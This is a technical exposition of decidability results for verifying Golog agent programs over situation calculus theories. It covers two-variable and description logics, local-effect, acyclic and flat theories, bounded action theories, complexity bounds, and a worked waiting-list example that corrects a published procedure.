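As with the coffee robot's liveness property, no finite run can refute the claim that the machine keeps returning, unless the machine gets stuck. No finite run can confirm it either, because the machine may stop returning later. Deciding whether the claim is true is strictly harder than the halting problem. Even an algorithm that was given the answer to any halting question could not decide it for all machines.

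The general problem is harder still, because the program may choose between several rules that apply at the same moment. It can therefore imitate nondeterministic Turing machines, whose next step is not always fixed. In the 1980s, David Harel and others showed that deciding whether such a machine has at least one run that returns to q infinitely often is highly undecidable in the strict sense. Verifying LTL and CTL\* properties is therefore also highly undecidable, but checking only safety properties from a fully known start is no harder than the halting problem.

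### What undecidability leaves possible

These results rule out a single procedure that stops with the correct answer for every program and property. Faster computers and better heuristics can't change this, although they may increase the number of programs for which a verifier finds an answer in reasonable time. A verifier that never gives a wrong answer must fail to answer in infinitely many cases. If it failed in only finitely many, adding a list of the correct answers for those cases would produce a procedure that always works.

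The results do not imply that any particular program is impossible to verify. The coffee robot's program has a pick operator inside an endless loop, like the program that simulates a Turing machine, yet the graph method verified it in a few iterations. The robot's queue has only k places, so it can't store an unlimited chain of people. Undecidability still allows methods like this one, which give correct answers but may never stop on some programs. If the method runs out of time, that is not evidence that the program is faulty or correct.

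One could also fix a finite set of objects in advance, as with the list of fifty employees. Verification then becomes decidable, as De Giacomo and colleagues note, and a simulated Turing machine would have only a finite tape.

The other option is to accept only programs from a class for which some verification procedure always stops. The three restrictions define one such class. Each is a condition on the form of the program and its axioms, so the programmer can use a simple syntax check to find out, before verification begins, whether an answer is guaranteed.

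## Programs over two-variable and description logics

Restricting formulas to two variables removes one of the two obstacles to the graph method, because an algorithm can then decide whether two labels are equivalent. Mortimer proved in 1975 that validity is decidable for FO2, which is C2 without the counting quantifiers.

Two names go further than one might expect, because a formula can use a name again once it no longer needs the old object. Claßen and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence about a path of three steps along a relation R:

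    ∃x∃y( R(x, y) ∧ ∃x( R(y, x) ∧ ∃y R(x, y) ) )

The inner ∃x reuses x for the third object on the path, and the last ∃y reuses y for the fourth. Reusing variables this way works for a path of any fixed length. It fails for transitivity, since "if the cup is in the box and the box is in the van, the cup is in the van" relates three objects at once. Fluents can also have at most two arguments.

Description logics are a family of logics for classes of objects and the relations between them. People use them for medical terminologies and other large vocabularies, and their designers usually take care to keep reasoning decidable. In ALC, one of the basic ones, the class of rooms that contain something dirty is

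    Room ⊓ ∃contains.Dirty

The ALC description Room ⊓ ∃contains.Dirty means the same as the formula Room(x) ∧ ∃y(contains(x, y) ∧ Dirty(y)). One can nest such descriptions to any depth, and the translation then alternates between x and y. ALC therefore needs only two variables, as do most description logics.

### Programs as automata

In 2010, Baader, Liu and ul Mehdi proved a version of the verification problem decidable using the description logic ALC. They described actions in a language built on ALC and wrote properties in LTL with ALC statements in place of propositions. They represented the program as a Büchi automaton, a finite graph that accepts an infinite sequence of actions if some path for the sequence passes through marked nodes infinitely often. They showed that checking a property on all accepted sequences reduces to description logic reasoning.

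The automaton only approximates a Golog program because it has no tests. In the coffee robot's program, the robot waits only if the queue is empty. An automaton for the same loop has to allow waiting at any time, so it accepts the sequence in which Sue asks for coffee and the robot waits forever. If a property holds for all accepted sequences, it also holds for the program, because the automaton accepts every sequence the program can produce. But the check that the robot serves every request would give a false alarm, because it would fail on a sequence the program can't produce.

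In 2013, Baader and Zarrieß restored tests, and with them conditionals and while loops. They required every action to be ground, meaning that the program names its objects, as in bringCoffee(Sue). They proved that a finite transition system can produce the same sequences of actions as the program's infinite one. According to Zarrieß and Claßen, actions in this setting could still only add and delete basic facts, as in the early planning system STRIPS. The 2014 results are for the more expressive C2 instead of ALC, with actions described by successor state axioms.

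### Why the labels settle

Two variables alone do not make the graph method stop, because the ever-longer labels for the robot that wanders through a building can all be written with two. The trouble comes from the pick operator, which lets the robot enter rooms without limit. Claßen and colleagues allow the program to pick only from a finite list:

    πx:{c₁, …, cₖ}. δ

This abbreviates a choice between k copies of δ, one for each name on the list. All actions are then ground. With two rooms on the list, the wandering robot's program is

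    loop:
      πy:{r₁, r₂}. (∃x. At(x) ∧ Door(x, y))?; goTo(y)

Suppose again that the robot never gets stuck, and write Next(r) for "the robot is in a room with a door to r". The labels for reaching a laboratory are now:

    start:        ∃x. At(x) ∧ Lab(x)
    iteration 1:  … ∨ (Next(r₁) ∧ Lab(r₁)) ∨ (Next(r₂) ∧ Lab(r₂))
    iteration 2:  … ∨ (Next(r₁) ∧ Door(r₁, r₂) ∧ Lab(r₂))
                    ∨ (Next(r₂) ∧ Door(r₂, r₁) ∧ Lab(r₁))
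    iteration 3:  nothing new

The third iteration covers routes such as r₁, r₂, r₁. If r₁ is a laboratory, the robot already reached it on the first step, so the label stays the same. With m rooms on the list, the label cannot change after m iterations.

This works for every context-free theory. In this example of a context-free axiom, no action changes which objects are fragile:

    □ [a]Broken(x) ≡ (a = drop(x) ∧ Fragile(x)) ∨ (Broken(x) ∧ a ≠ repair(x))

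In such a theory, a ground action writes the same values every time, whatever happened before it. If it occurs twice in a sequence, the later occurrence overwrites everything the earlier one wrote, so removing the earlier one does not change the result. Regression therefore needs to consider only sequences in which no action repeats. Counting the empty sequence, there are five of these for two actions and 16 for three.

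The method regresses only formulas that come from the property, the program's tests and the preconditions, so there are finitely many of these too. Every label is a Boolean combination of the regressed formulas, so there are finitely many labels up to equivalence. Each iteration can only strengthen the labels, for "always", or weaken them, for "until". A label that changes therefore can't return to an earlier value, and the labels eventually stop changing.

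For local-effect theories, the argument has to change because the effect of an action may depend on the current state. A light switch is enough to show why:

    □ [a]On ≡ (a = press ∧ ¬On) ∨ (On ∧ a ≠ press)

Regressing On through one press gives ¬On, and through two presses gives On again. The second press does matter. But the labels still have only finitely many values, because a ground action can change facts only about the objects it names. Claßen and colleagues give an axiom for doors with keys. By this axiom, door x is locked after an action exactly if the robot has just locked it with some key y for which HaveKey(y) is true, or if it was locked before and the action did not unlock it. For the ground action lock(door1, key1), this condition simplifies to

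    ( x = door1 ∧ HaveKey(key1) ) ∨ Locked(x)

So regression adds only equations with named objects and statements about named objects, such as HaveKey(key1). With n such statements, there are 2^(2ⁿ) non-equivalent Boolean combinations. This number exceeds four billion for n = 5, but it is finite, so the labels must again stop changing eventually. The proof requires conditions like HaveKey(y) to be quantifier-free. It does not depend on FO2, and any other decidable logic, such as C2, would also work for the equivalence tests.

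### What a finite list leaves out

Claßen and colleagues apply this to their dish robot, with two dishes d₁ and d₂ and two rooms r₁ and r₂ on the lists. They ask whether a dish x in a room y can stay dirty forever (⟨⟨δ⟩⟩G DirtyDish(x, y)). Both nodes of the graph start with the label DirtyDish(x, y). The pre-image adds the four combinations of a listed dish and a listed room, because a new request can make any of these true. The "always" procedure then removes them by taking the conjunction with the old label. The labels are unchanged after one iteration, so the answer is DirtyDish(x, y). A dish can stay dirty forever exactly if it is dirty at the start, since the robot may never choose its room.

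The lists are finite, but tests, axioms and the initial database can still quantify over an infinite domain, most of whose objects have no name in the program.

However, limiting the robot to the listed objects can change what the program does. The dish robot loads dishes while ∃x.DirtyDish(x, y) is true, and that test covers all dishes, not only the listed ones. Suppose a third dish, d₃, is dirty in room r₁. Claßen and colleagues assume for this example that every action is always possible, so once the robot enters r₁, it loads d₁ and d₂ over and over and never leaves. With the original pick operator, it could have loaded d₃. A verifier will find this problem when checking whether the robot can always get back to the kitchen. To prevent it, the programmer has to add to the initial database that only d₁ and d₂ can be dirty.

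The lists also make the program longer, since each pick becomes one copy per name, and nesting picks multiplies the number of copies. They also rule out programs that serve people not listed in advance, as the original coffee robot's program does.

### Effects as sets of facts

The dish property above does not cover a dish that becomes dirty an hour after the start and then stays dirty. The LTL formula for this case, FG DirtyDish(d₁, r₁), lies outside the part of ESG that the graph method handles. For LTL and CTL\*, Zarrieß and Claßen instead build a finite transition system that satisfies the same temporal formulas as the program's infinite one, and then run an ordinary model checker on it. The program may use only ground actions, and the theory must be local-effect, although effect conditions may now contain quantifiers.

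They start from the observation that one can write down everything a ground local-effect action does as a finite set of literals, which are basic facts or their negations. In an example from Zarrieß and Claßen, move(x, y, z) moves block x from block y to block z. If A is on B, and A and C have nothing on top of them, then move(A, B, C) has these effects:

    { On(A, C), ¬On(A, B), Clear(B), ¬Clear(C) }

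Now let the robot move A back to B. The new effects are

    { On(A, B), ¬On(A, C), Clear(C), ¬Clear(B) }

To combine two sets, we remove from the older set every literal that the newer one contradicts, then add the newer set. Here the newer set contradicts all four older literals, so only the newer ones remain. The robot can produce infinitely many histories by moving A back and forth, but the accumulated effects are always one of these two sets, or the empty set at the start. In general, each of n basic facts is either untouched, made true or made false, so there are at most 3ⁿ such sets.

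Regression through a whole set takes a single step. For example, the sentence ∃x.Clear(x) holds after the first set of effects exactly if this holds before it:

    ∃x( (Clear(x) ∧ x ≠ C) ∨ x = B )

The truth of a sentence after any history thus depends on only two things, the initial world and the accumulated effects.

### Types of worlds

There are still infinitely many initial worlds. To group them, Zarrieß and Claßen collect the sentences that can make a difference to the program or the property, which they call the context. It contains

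- the tests in the program;
- the preconditions of its ground actions;
- the conditions under which these actions have effects, along with the facts they can make false;
- the first-order sentences in the temporal property;
- the negations of all these.

The type of a world records, for each sentence in the context and each possible set of effects, whether the sentence would be true after those effects. Truth at the start isn't enough to define the type, because worlds that initially agree on every sentence in the context may disagree after a few actions.

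Zarrieß and Claßen illustrate this with a program that consists of the single action remove(b), which takes object b off a table. All that we know at the start is OnTable(b). The context contains OnTable(b), ∃x.OnTable(x) and their negations. There is only one fact that the program can change, so there are three sets of effects: the empty set, {OnTable(b)} and {¬OnTable(b)}. In world w₀, b is the only object on the table. In w₁, there is at least one other. Here are the six elements of each type:

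| Effects | Element for OnTable(b), both worlds | Element for ∃x.OnTable(x) in w₀ | Element for ∃x.OnTable(x) in w₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | true | true | true |
| OnTable(b) | true | true | true |
| ¬OnTable(b) | false | false | true |

The two types differ in one element, ∃x(OnTable(x) ∧ x ≠ b), which is true only if something other than b is on the table. It results from regressing ∃x.OnTable(x) through ¬OnTable(b). Six entries allow 64 combinations of true and false, but the initial database and the logic rule out all but these two, so the infinitely many worlds in which b is on the table fall into two types. The table also has a harmless row for an effect that this program can never produce, since it has no action for putting b on the table.

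To find the types, a procedure goes through every assignment of true or false to the sentences. For each one, it regresses the sentences to the initial situation and checks whether they are consistent with the initial database. This check is decidable because all of these sentences are in C2.

### A finite system with the same properties

Zarrieß and Claßen treat two states of the original transition system as equivalent if their worlds have the same type and they have the same accumulated effects and remaining program. They prove that this equivalence is a bisimulation. The type and the effects determine which context sentences are true, and those sentences determine which actions are possible, what the actions do, and what remains of the program. Any step from one state therefore has a matching step from each equivalent state.

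Merging equivalent states gives the quotient system. Each of its states is a triple of a type, a set of effects and a remaining program, and there are finitely many of each. For the program remove(b) in a world of type τ₀, the type of w₀, the system looks like this:

    (τ₀, ∅, remove(b))  —— remove(b) ——→  (τ₀, {¬OnTable(b)}, empty program)

After that, only the artificial action ε can happen. An action changes the situation but not the world, so the type never changes and the quotient system splits into separate pieces, one for each type. The formula F¬∃x.OnTable(x), which means that the table is eventually empty, is true on the piece for τ₀ and false on the piece for w₁'s type, so it is satisfiable in this program but not valid.

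The last step is to replace each context sentence with a propositional symbol in both the property and the system. An ordinary model checker can then determine whether the system satisfies the property. Claßen and colleagues suggested NuSMV.

These properties can't have a temporal operator within the scope of a quantifier over objects, so ∃x.G DirtyDish(x, r₁) is not allowed. This restricts little for programs of this kind, because one can write a separate formula for each dish on the list, and facts about the other dishes never change, since no action can affect them.

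### What the procedure costs

NEXPTIME is the class of problems that a machine can solve in exponential time if it may guess and then check its guess. For 2-NEXPTIME, the time may be doubly exponential, which means 2^(2^p(n)) for an input of size n and some polynomial p. Zarrieß and Claßen prove that 2-NEXPTIME is enough to decide whether an LTL formula is satisfiable in a program. The bound comes about as follows:

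1. The context is about as large as the program, its axioms and the property together. But the number of possible sets of effects is exponential in the number of basic facts, so a type is exponentially large. With ten facts there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sets. If the context has 20 sentences, not counting negations, a type then has 1,180,980 elements.
2. The machine guesses one type. One is enough, because every run takes place in a single world.
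3. It checks that the guess is consistent, which means testing whether an exponentially large set of C2 sentences has a model. Consistency in C2 is in NEXPTIME, and exponential time for an exponentially large input is doubly exponential time.
4. It constructs the piece of the quotient system for this type. The number of remaining programs is at most exponential in the length of the program. (Interleaving drives it up: ten concurrent programs with four stages each have 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations.) Multiplied by the number of effect sets, this is still exponential.
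5. It translates the LTL formula into an automaton and searches the automaton and the system together for a suitable run. This costs less than the third step.

For CTL\*, only the last step differs. Model checking takes polynomial space in the size of the system and the formula, which here means exponential space and hence at most doubly exponential time. Zarrieß and Claßen show that the total is again 2-NEXPTIME. The same bound applies to CTL, a fragment of CTL\*. Claßen and colleagues prove that the graph method terminates but give no bound on its running time.

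2-NEXPTIME is an upper bound, and none of these papers proves a matching lower bound. The method becomes computationally demanding in the third step, which needs the truth value of every context sentence for every possible combination of effects, even combinations that the program never reaches.

### Actions that affect unnamed objects

Local-effect theories exclude many ordinary actions. If a robot moves a briefcase, everything in it moves too, although the action names only the briefcase. Verification is undecidable if arbitrary effects are allowed, but it remains decidable with some non-local effects. *Decidable Verification of Golog Programs over Non-Local Effect Actions* (Zarrieß and Claßen, 2016) identifies two classes of such effects.

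They divide the condition for each effect into two parts. The effect descriptor determines which objects the action affects, and the context condition determines whether the action has the effect. In their main example, an agent manages servers that host virtual machines. If it migrates machine v from server s to server s′ and s′ is not overloaded, all processes x that run on v become available. Here Runs(v, x) is the effect descriptor and ¬Ovl(s′) is the context condition.

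The fluents form a graph, with an edge from F to F′ if F′ occurs in an effect descriptor for F. In the briefcase example, the only edge is from At to In, because the briefcase's contents determine which objects move. A theory is acyclic if this graph has no cycles. Context conditions don't add edges because, once the program names its actions, a context condition is a sentence without free variables, and the type of the world already records whether it is true.

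A fire that spreads between rooms shows how a cycle causes trouble. Let the action spread set fire to every room next to a burning one:

    □ [a]Burning(x) ≡ ( a = spread ∧ ∃y( Burning(y) ∧ NextTo(y, x) ) ) ∨ Burning(x)

Burning occurs in its own effect descriptor. Regressing Burning(x) through n occurrences of spread gives a formula which means that some room at most n steps from x is burning, and each n gives a new formula. Zarrieß and Claßen's proof of undecidability uses the same pattern. They represent a counter as a mark on an endless chain of objects, and an increment moves the mark to the next object, so its new position depends on its old one. Marvin Minsky showed in 1967 that two such counters are enough to simulate any computer.

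Without cycles, the descriptors can't grow forever. Suppose the robot puts a cup in the briefcase, takes out a pen and then moves the briefcase to the office. These objects are now in the office because of the move:

    x = briefcase ∨ x = cup ∨ ( In(x, briefcase) ∧ x ≠ pen )

In(x, briefcase) refers to the initial contents, which may include any number of unnamed objects. Putting things in and taking them out are local effects, so the actions can change In only in finitely many ways. The move depends on In only at the moment it happens, so there are only finitely many descriptions of what it moves. The proof for all acyclic theories repeats this argument one level of the graph at a time. A fluent's descriptors mention only fluents further down, for which the number of possible effects is already known to be finite.

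The rest of the method is the same, except that the accumulated effects are now pairs of a fluent and a formula for the affected objects. CTL\* properties are therefore decidable for programs with ground actions over acyclic C2 theories. Zarrieß and Claßen state no complexity bound. In their construction, the possible effects at one level come from all subsets of the effects at the level below, so the number of possible effects can grow exponentially or faster with each level.

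The other class is the flat theories, whose effect descriptors contain no quantifiers but may form cycles. For example, an action that turns every red traffic light green and every green one red creates a cycle between Red and Green, but performing it twice restores the original state. Regression can't introduce quantifiers into these descriptors, and there are only finitely many quantifier-free formulas, up to equivalence, over two variables and a fixed set of names and fluents. The fire example is neither acyclic nor flat. A programmer can check whether a theory is in either class by inspecting its axioms.

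The server theory is both acyclic and flat. The example program migrates a machine whenever its server is overloaded, while attacks and repairs happen at the same time. Zarrieß and Claßen want to verify that all processes on machine vm can be available again and again even if both servers are repeatedly overloaded. Their formula is an implication, with the premise that both servers are overloaded at the same time infinitely often on all runs. This is false, because on one run the environment does nothing but repair the first server, so the implication is true whether or not the agent does anything useful. To express the intended property, the two conditions have to apply to the same run:

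    E( GF( Ovl(s₁) ∧ Ovl(s₂) ) ∧ GF ∀x( Runs(vm, x) ⊃ Avail(x) ) )

This is also a CTL\* formula, so verifying it is decidable. It is false in worlds where the attacks can't overload both servers, since an attack works only on a server that hosts malware.

The coffee robot fits into the acyclic class if its customers come from a finite list. Replace the queue with one fluent per place, so that Placeᵢ(x) means that x is in place i. When the robot selects a request, everybody moves up:

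    Placeᵢ(x) holds after selectRequest(p) exactly if Placeᵢ₊₁(x) held before

The action changes facts about people it does not name and depends on the current queue, so it is neither local-effect nor context-free. But each place in the queue depends only on the one behind it, and the dependencies end at the back. A terminating procedure can therefore check the liveness property with the fairness condition, written out once for each person on the list, if extra fluents record who has just asked, whom the robot has just selected, and whether the robot made the last move.

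### Later extensions

Researchers have since extended these results to other versions of Golog. *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (2022) reports that verifying LTL properties is decidable for programs over ALCOK, a description logic that can also express what an agent knows. The thesis *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) reports decidability for acyclic theories in decision-theoretic Golog, which adds probabilities and rewards. However, verification remains undecidable for programs that act on degrees of belief, even if all effects are local. For ordinary Golog programs over C2, the overview of related work in *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* lists no wider decidable classes than the acyclic and flat theories of 2016.

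## Theories in which few facts hold at a time

The two-variable methods cover the coffee robot only if its customers come from a finite list. The original robot brings coffee to anyone who asks, but it never has more than k requests pending. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi used this kind of limit to define another decidable class in *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories and Decidable Verification* (2012).

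A situation is executable if every action in its history was possible when it happened. An action theory is bounded by b if at most b object tuples belong to each fluent in every executable situation. (The printed formula has "fewer than b", but the examples use "at most b", which shifts the bound by one.) The domain of objects is still infinite, and an endless run can involve infinitely many objects, because the bound limits only how many facts hold at the same time.

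The standard example of such a theory is a warehouse with k storage locations and a shipping dock. The fluent At(x, l) means that item x is at location l. An item can arrive only if the dock is empty, a robot can move an item only to a free location, and items leave from the dock. So at most k + 1 facts of the form At(x, l) can hold at any time, although the number of items that pass through the warehouse is unlimited.

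The coffee robot's theory is also bounded once its queue is again represented by one fluent Placeᵢ per place, which is necessary because bounded theories have no functions other than constants. Each of these fluents holds for at most one person at a time. The limit also covers relations that never change, such as which rooms have a door between them, because the definition treats every predicate as a fluent.

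### Reasons to expect a bound, and ways to get one

De Giacomo and colleagues give two reasons to think that many practical theories are bounded. One is that facts do not last forever, because almost everything changes eventually, even if we don't know how. The other is that an agent forgets what it never uses and gives up what it can't confirm, so it knows a limited number of things at any moment.

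Neither reason establishes a bound. If every request ends within a day but the number of requests per day keeps growing, the number open at once has no limit. A limit on what an agent knows does not limit what is true in the office, which is what an action theory normally describes. (Theories of bounded belief, which limit the agent's knowledge directly, are a separate topic.) De Giacomo and colleagues prefer a pragmatic argument. They point to relations with a natural capacity, such as the passengers in a plane or the cars in a parking lot, and give three ways to construct bounded theories.

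The simplest way to keep a theory bounded is to block any action that would exceed the bound. One adds to each action's precondition the requirement that every fluent still has at most b tuples after the action, and regression turns this into a formula about the current situation. For a phone that stores photos, taking a new photo then requires that at most b − 1 photos are already stored. Such a theory can reach a dead end if it has no actions that remove facts, so De Giacomo and colleagues advise including some. Blocking an action of the environment also adds the assumption that nobody performs it when the limit has been reached, just as the coffee robot's theory includes the assumption that nobody asks for coffee when the queue is full.

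Another way to keep the number of facts bounded is to use only actions that remove at least as many facts from each fluent as they add. In a blocks world where the table is itself an object, moving block A from B to the table removes On(A, B) and adds On(A, Table), so the number of facts stays the same. With a separate fluent OnTable, the same move adds a fact to OnTable and removes none from it. It is often easy to see whether a theory has this property, but no algorithm can decide it in general. The condition as printed also counts tuples that satisfy the axiom's condition for removal but were not in the fluent, so an action could add a new fact each time and "remove" one that never held. The theorem that such theories are bounded requires counting only the facts that the action really removes.

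The last way to limit how many facts hold at a time is to let them fade. The theory replaces a fluent F with copies F₀, …, F_ℓ, and F(x) holds if at least one copy holds for x. A new fact enters F_ℓ. Each later action that neither removes nor renews the fact moves it down one copy, and after F₀ it disappears. If each action can add only a limited number of facts, the number of facts in each copy stays bounded. De Giacomo and colleagues apply this to a robot that cleans rooms. After ℓ further actions without cleaning a room again, the robot is about to forget that the room was clean. Proofs about such a theory concern what the robot remembers, so "room 5 is not clean" only means that the robot has no recent record of cleaning it.

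### Checking that a theory is bounded

One can also take an arbitrary theory and a number b and check whether the theory is bounded by b. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that this is decidable if the initial situation is known to be bounded by b. It would be circular to apply their verification method directly, since it works only for bounded theories. Their way around this takes three steps:

1. Let N be the sentence "no action that is possible now would put more than b tuples into a fluent". Regression turns N into a first-order sentence about the current situation. The theory is bounded by b exactly if AG N holds, that is, if N is true in every executable situation.
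2. Construct a copy of the theory in which every action also requires N.
3. Check AG N on the copy.

The copy is bounded, because actions are possible only while N holds, and N guarantees that the next situation is within the bound. While N holds, the copy behaves exactly like the original. If the original ever exceeds the bound, the last situation before it does so is still within the bound, so the copy can reach it too, and N is false there.

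No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary first-order description of the initial situation meets the condition of being bounded by b, since such an algorithm could be used to decide whether first-order sentences are satisfiable. But the programmer usually knows that the initial situation is bounded, for example because the warehouse starts out empty.

The check also needs a value for the bound b. Trying 1, 2, 3 and so on eventually finds one if the theory is bounded, but otherwise the search never ends. No algorithm can avoid this in general, because a theory can simulate a Turing machine and add one new fact at each step, so that it is bounded exactly if the machine halts.

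### Why renamed states behave alike

An example is a theory with one fluent, Waiting(x), and two actions. The action add(x) puts x on the waiting list and is possible if x is not on the list and at most one person is on it. The action serve(x) takes x off the list and is possible if x is on it. The theory has no names for particular people and is bounded by 2.

A situation in which Sue and Bill are waiting is isomorphic to one in which Ann and Tom are waiting, because renaming the people turns the facts of one into the facts of the other. In general, an isomorphism is a one-to-one renaming of all objects that maps the facts of one situation exactly onto the facts of the other and leaves every constant mentioned in the theory unchanged.

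No first-order formula over Waiting can distinguish these two situations, because it contains no names for particular people. Preconditions and successor state axioms are such formulas, so if serve(Sue) is possible in one situation, the corresponding action serve(Ann) is possible in the other, and the same renaming turns one result into the other. Calvanese and colleagues call systems with this property generic and note that all situation calculus theories have it. The property fails if the domain has built-in structure. For example, if the objects were numbers with their usual order, 3 and 4 could behave differently from 3 and 7.

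The renaming argument also shows that the only new objects an action can bring into the facts are those it names. Suppose that serving Sue also put Tom on the list, although the action, the theory and the current facts don't mention him. Nothing distinguishes Tom from the infinitely many other people who are not on the list, so the action would have to add all of them, which would violate the bound.

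With at most b tuples per fluent, there are only finitely many ways to arrange the facts, up to renaming. These are called isomorphism types. The waiting list has three, with nobody, one person or two people waiting. The objects in the current facts, together with the theory's constants, are called the active objects. Their number is at most

    b′ = b · (sum of the numbers of arguments of all fluents) + (number of constants in the theory)

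Merging all situations of the same type turns the infinite tree of situations into a finite system. If each first-order formula in a property is a sentence about one situation, this merging is a bisimulation, so an ordinary model checker can check the property on the finite system instead of the tree.

This also works when the initial state is only partly known. If we know only that somebody is waiting, the initial situation has one of two types, with either one or two people on the list. In general, the procedure takes b′ objects, lists every arrangement of facts on them, and keeps those that satisfy the initial database. A property follows from the theory if it holds from every arrangement kept. The initial database may be any set of first-order sentences that implies the bound.

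### Following one object over time

In the version of the mu-calculus that De Giacomo and colleagues use for action theories, a formula can pick out an object now and refer to it later, under one condition. The predicate LIVE(x) means that x is an active object in the current situation, and a formula may refer to x after a step only if x was live before it. In the warehouse, for example, we can require that for every item in stock, it is always possible to keep it until it leaves. With InStock(x) for ∃l At(x, l), this is

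    νZ. ∀x( InStock(x) ⊃ μY. ¬InStock(x) ∨ ( LIVE(x) ∧ ⟨−⟩Y ) ) ∧ [−]Z

The part that begins with μY means that some sequence of steps leads to a situation in which x is gone, and that x stays live until then. The outer νZ requires this in every reachable situation.

If formulas can refer to the same object across situations, it isn't safe to merge all situations of the same type. Suppose Sue and Bill are waiting and the next action serves Sue. Now only Bill is waiting, and this situation is isomorphic to one where only Sue is waiting. If the finite system went from the first state to one where only Sue is waiting, Bill would appear to have left and Sue to have stayed.

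De Giacomo and colleagues therefore also require, before reusing an existing state, that the renaming leave unchanged every object that was active just before the step. In the example, the system needs a state where Bill is waiting and Sue is not. The system is still finite because names can be reused. Once Sue is no longer active, no formula can refer back to her, so the next new customer may be called Sue. The construction needs at most 2b′ + N objects, where N is the largest number of arguments of any action. For the waiting list, this bound is five.

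The LIVE condition prevents formulas from expressing properties of objects that disappear and return. In the warehouse, any item that has been shipped may arrive again, but the closest formula in this logic is false because an item is not live while it is away. Calvanese and colleagues study a logic without this condition, in which a variable must refer to a live object when the formula introduces it but may keep referring to that object after it disappears. Verification over bounded theories is still decidable, but recycling a shipped item's name for a new item now makes a new arrival indistinguishable from a return. The finite system therefore needs more objects for formulas with more variables, whereas with the LIVE condition the same system works for every formula.

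Their other, more surprising result is that over bounded theories, whenever a formula of one of these logics distinguishes two states, some formula of the other does too. The warehouse example makes this plausible. Once an item is gone, it is just like any other absent item, so "this item can come back" is true exactly when some item that isn't in stock can arrive.

Calvanese and colleagues report, however, that earlier work showed LTL to be undecidable even for very simple bounded systems if its quantifiers can reach from one point of a run to later ones.

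### What the verification costs

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that verification is EXPTIME-complete for bounded theories with a completely known initial situation, which means it is among the hardest problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. Here the time is exponential in the bound b, assuming that the rest of the theory is small compared with the number of objects in a state and that fluents have a fixed maximum number of arguments.

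The upper bound on the running time follows from the construction. With m objects, there are exponentially many ways to arrange the facts, so there are exponentially many possible states. For example, five rooms can be connected by one-way doors in 9,608 different ways, even if layouts that differ only in the names of the rooms count as one. Testing whether two states are isomorphic takes at most exponential time, and model checking is then polynomial in the size of the finite system and of the formula.

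To show that the problem is this hard, De Giacomo and colleagues translate a kind of Turing machine with a limited tape into a bounded theory. In some of the machine's states, at least one next step must lead to acceptance, and in others, every next step must. The mu-calculus expresses these two cases with ⟨−⟩ and [−]. Deciding whether such a machine accepts its input is EXPTIME-complete, and EXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. Verification therefore needs exponential time in the worst case, although many theories reach only a small part of the possible states.

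### Keeping pick values out of the program text

These results cover everything a theory allows, without a program. Adding a ConGolog program makes the number of states infinite again, even if the theory is bounded, because the original semantics substitutes each picked object into the remaining program.

De Giacomo and colleagues solve this by storing the picked objects separately. They rename the pick variables so that no two pick operators share one. A configuration now has three parts:

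    (δ, x, s)

Here δ is the remaining program with its variables still in place, x is the environment (a list of the current value of each pick variable), and s is the situation. A step of πz.δ changes the value of z in x but does not change the program text. The paper proves that a configuration has the same steps as in the original semantics.

There are now finitely many remaining programs, and they work like the positions of a program counter. Their number is linear in the length of the program if nothing is interleaved, and exponential otherwise. The nodes of the characteristic graph also serve as program counter positions.

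Recursive procedures and concurrent iteration, two constructs of full ConGolog, are excluded because they can require unlimited memory even if the theory contains no facts. Recursive procedures can have an unlimited number of unfinished calls, and concurrent iteration can start an unlimited number of copies of a program.

The procedure for building the finite system then works as follows:

1. Start with the state that consists of the whole program, arbitrary pick values and the initial facts.
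2. Choose a state and compute its next steps. Infinitely many objects may be available to pick, but it is enough to try one of each kind.
3. For each result, look for an existing state with the same remaining program and isomorphic facts. If there is one, let the step lead there. Otherwise, add the result as a new state.
4. Repeat this until nothing changes.

The procedure stops because there are finitely many remaining programs and finitely many isomorphism types. De Giacomo and colleagues conclude that it is decidable whether a ConGolog program over a bounded theory satisfies a mu-calculus formula, even if the initial situation is not completely known. These formulas cannot follow an object from one situation to the next.

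### Five cases for a waiting list

A clerk who manages the waiting list shows that step 3, as printed, is not quite right. We add an action call(x), which is always possible and changes nothing. The clerk's program is

    loop:
      πx. call(x); (serve(x) | add(x))

The clerk calls somebody and then either serves them or puts them on the list, which starts empty. The program that remains to be run is either the whole loop or, after a call, (serve(x) | add(x)) followed by the loop.

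Up to renaming, the facts and the value of x can be combined in five ways. The table shows what can happen after a call in each case.

| Case | People waiting | Person called | Possible step | People waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | not waiting | add(x) | one |
| B | one | waiting | serve(x) | none |
| C | one | not waiting | add(x) | two |
| D | two | waiting | serve(x) | one |
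| E | two | not waiting | none | (stuck) |

In case E, the clerk cannot add the person because the list is full, and cannot serve them because they aren't on it. The program reaches this case after five actions: call(Sue), add(Sue), call(Bill), add(Bill), call(Ann).

The printed procedure compares only the fluents and the constants of two states. After a call, it therefore distinguishes three cases instead of five, since B and C both have one person waiting, and D and E both have two. It keeps whichever state it finds first and sends all the other steps there. The result depends on the order of the search:

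- If it finds B before C, the only step with one person waiting is to serve that person. In the finite system, two people are never on the list at the same time, which is false for the real program.
- If it finds C before B and D before E, the list can fill up, but the clerk always serves somebody when it is full. The system has no dead end, and a verifier would wrongly report that the program can't get stuck.
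- If it finds C before B and E before D, the system contains the dead end, but nobody is ever served.

The repair is to require the renaming to also map the pick values of one state to those of the other. Cases B and C then remain separate, as do D and E. The environment adds only one object per pick variable, so the number of types is still finite and the decidability theorem still holds. The paper's introduction supports this repair, since it stresses that the whole configuration, including the environment, is bounded.

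With this change, one pick variable and a list of at most b people give 2b + 1 cases for each remaining program. For b = 2, a second pick variable would raise the number from five to 13, because it also matters whether the two variables have the same value. Values that the program no longer needs can be ignored. At the start of the clerk's loop, the program no longer needs the old value of x and only the number of people waiting matters, so the complete system has eight states, three at the start of the loop and five after a call.

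Verifying the coffee robot with its k-place queue is now decidable even with an unlimited supply of customers. Its liveness property refers to the last action. To record this, we can add a fluent Last_A(x) for each type of action A, which holds only for the arguments of the most recent action and so never has more than one tuple. The property begins with "for every person p", but we can remove this quantifier. Let q be a name that the theory doesn't use. By the renaming argument, if the robot always eventually selects q after a request from q, the same is true for everybody the theory does not name. Each person it does name needs a separate check. The formula for q mentions no other person, so it is an ordinary LTL formula, and the mu-calculus for programs can express it.

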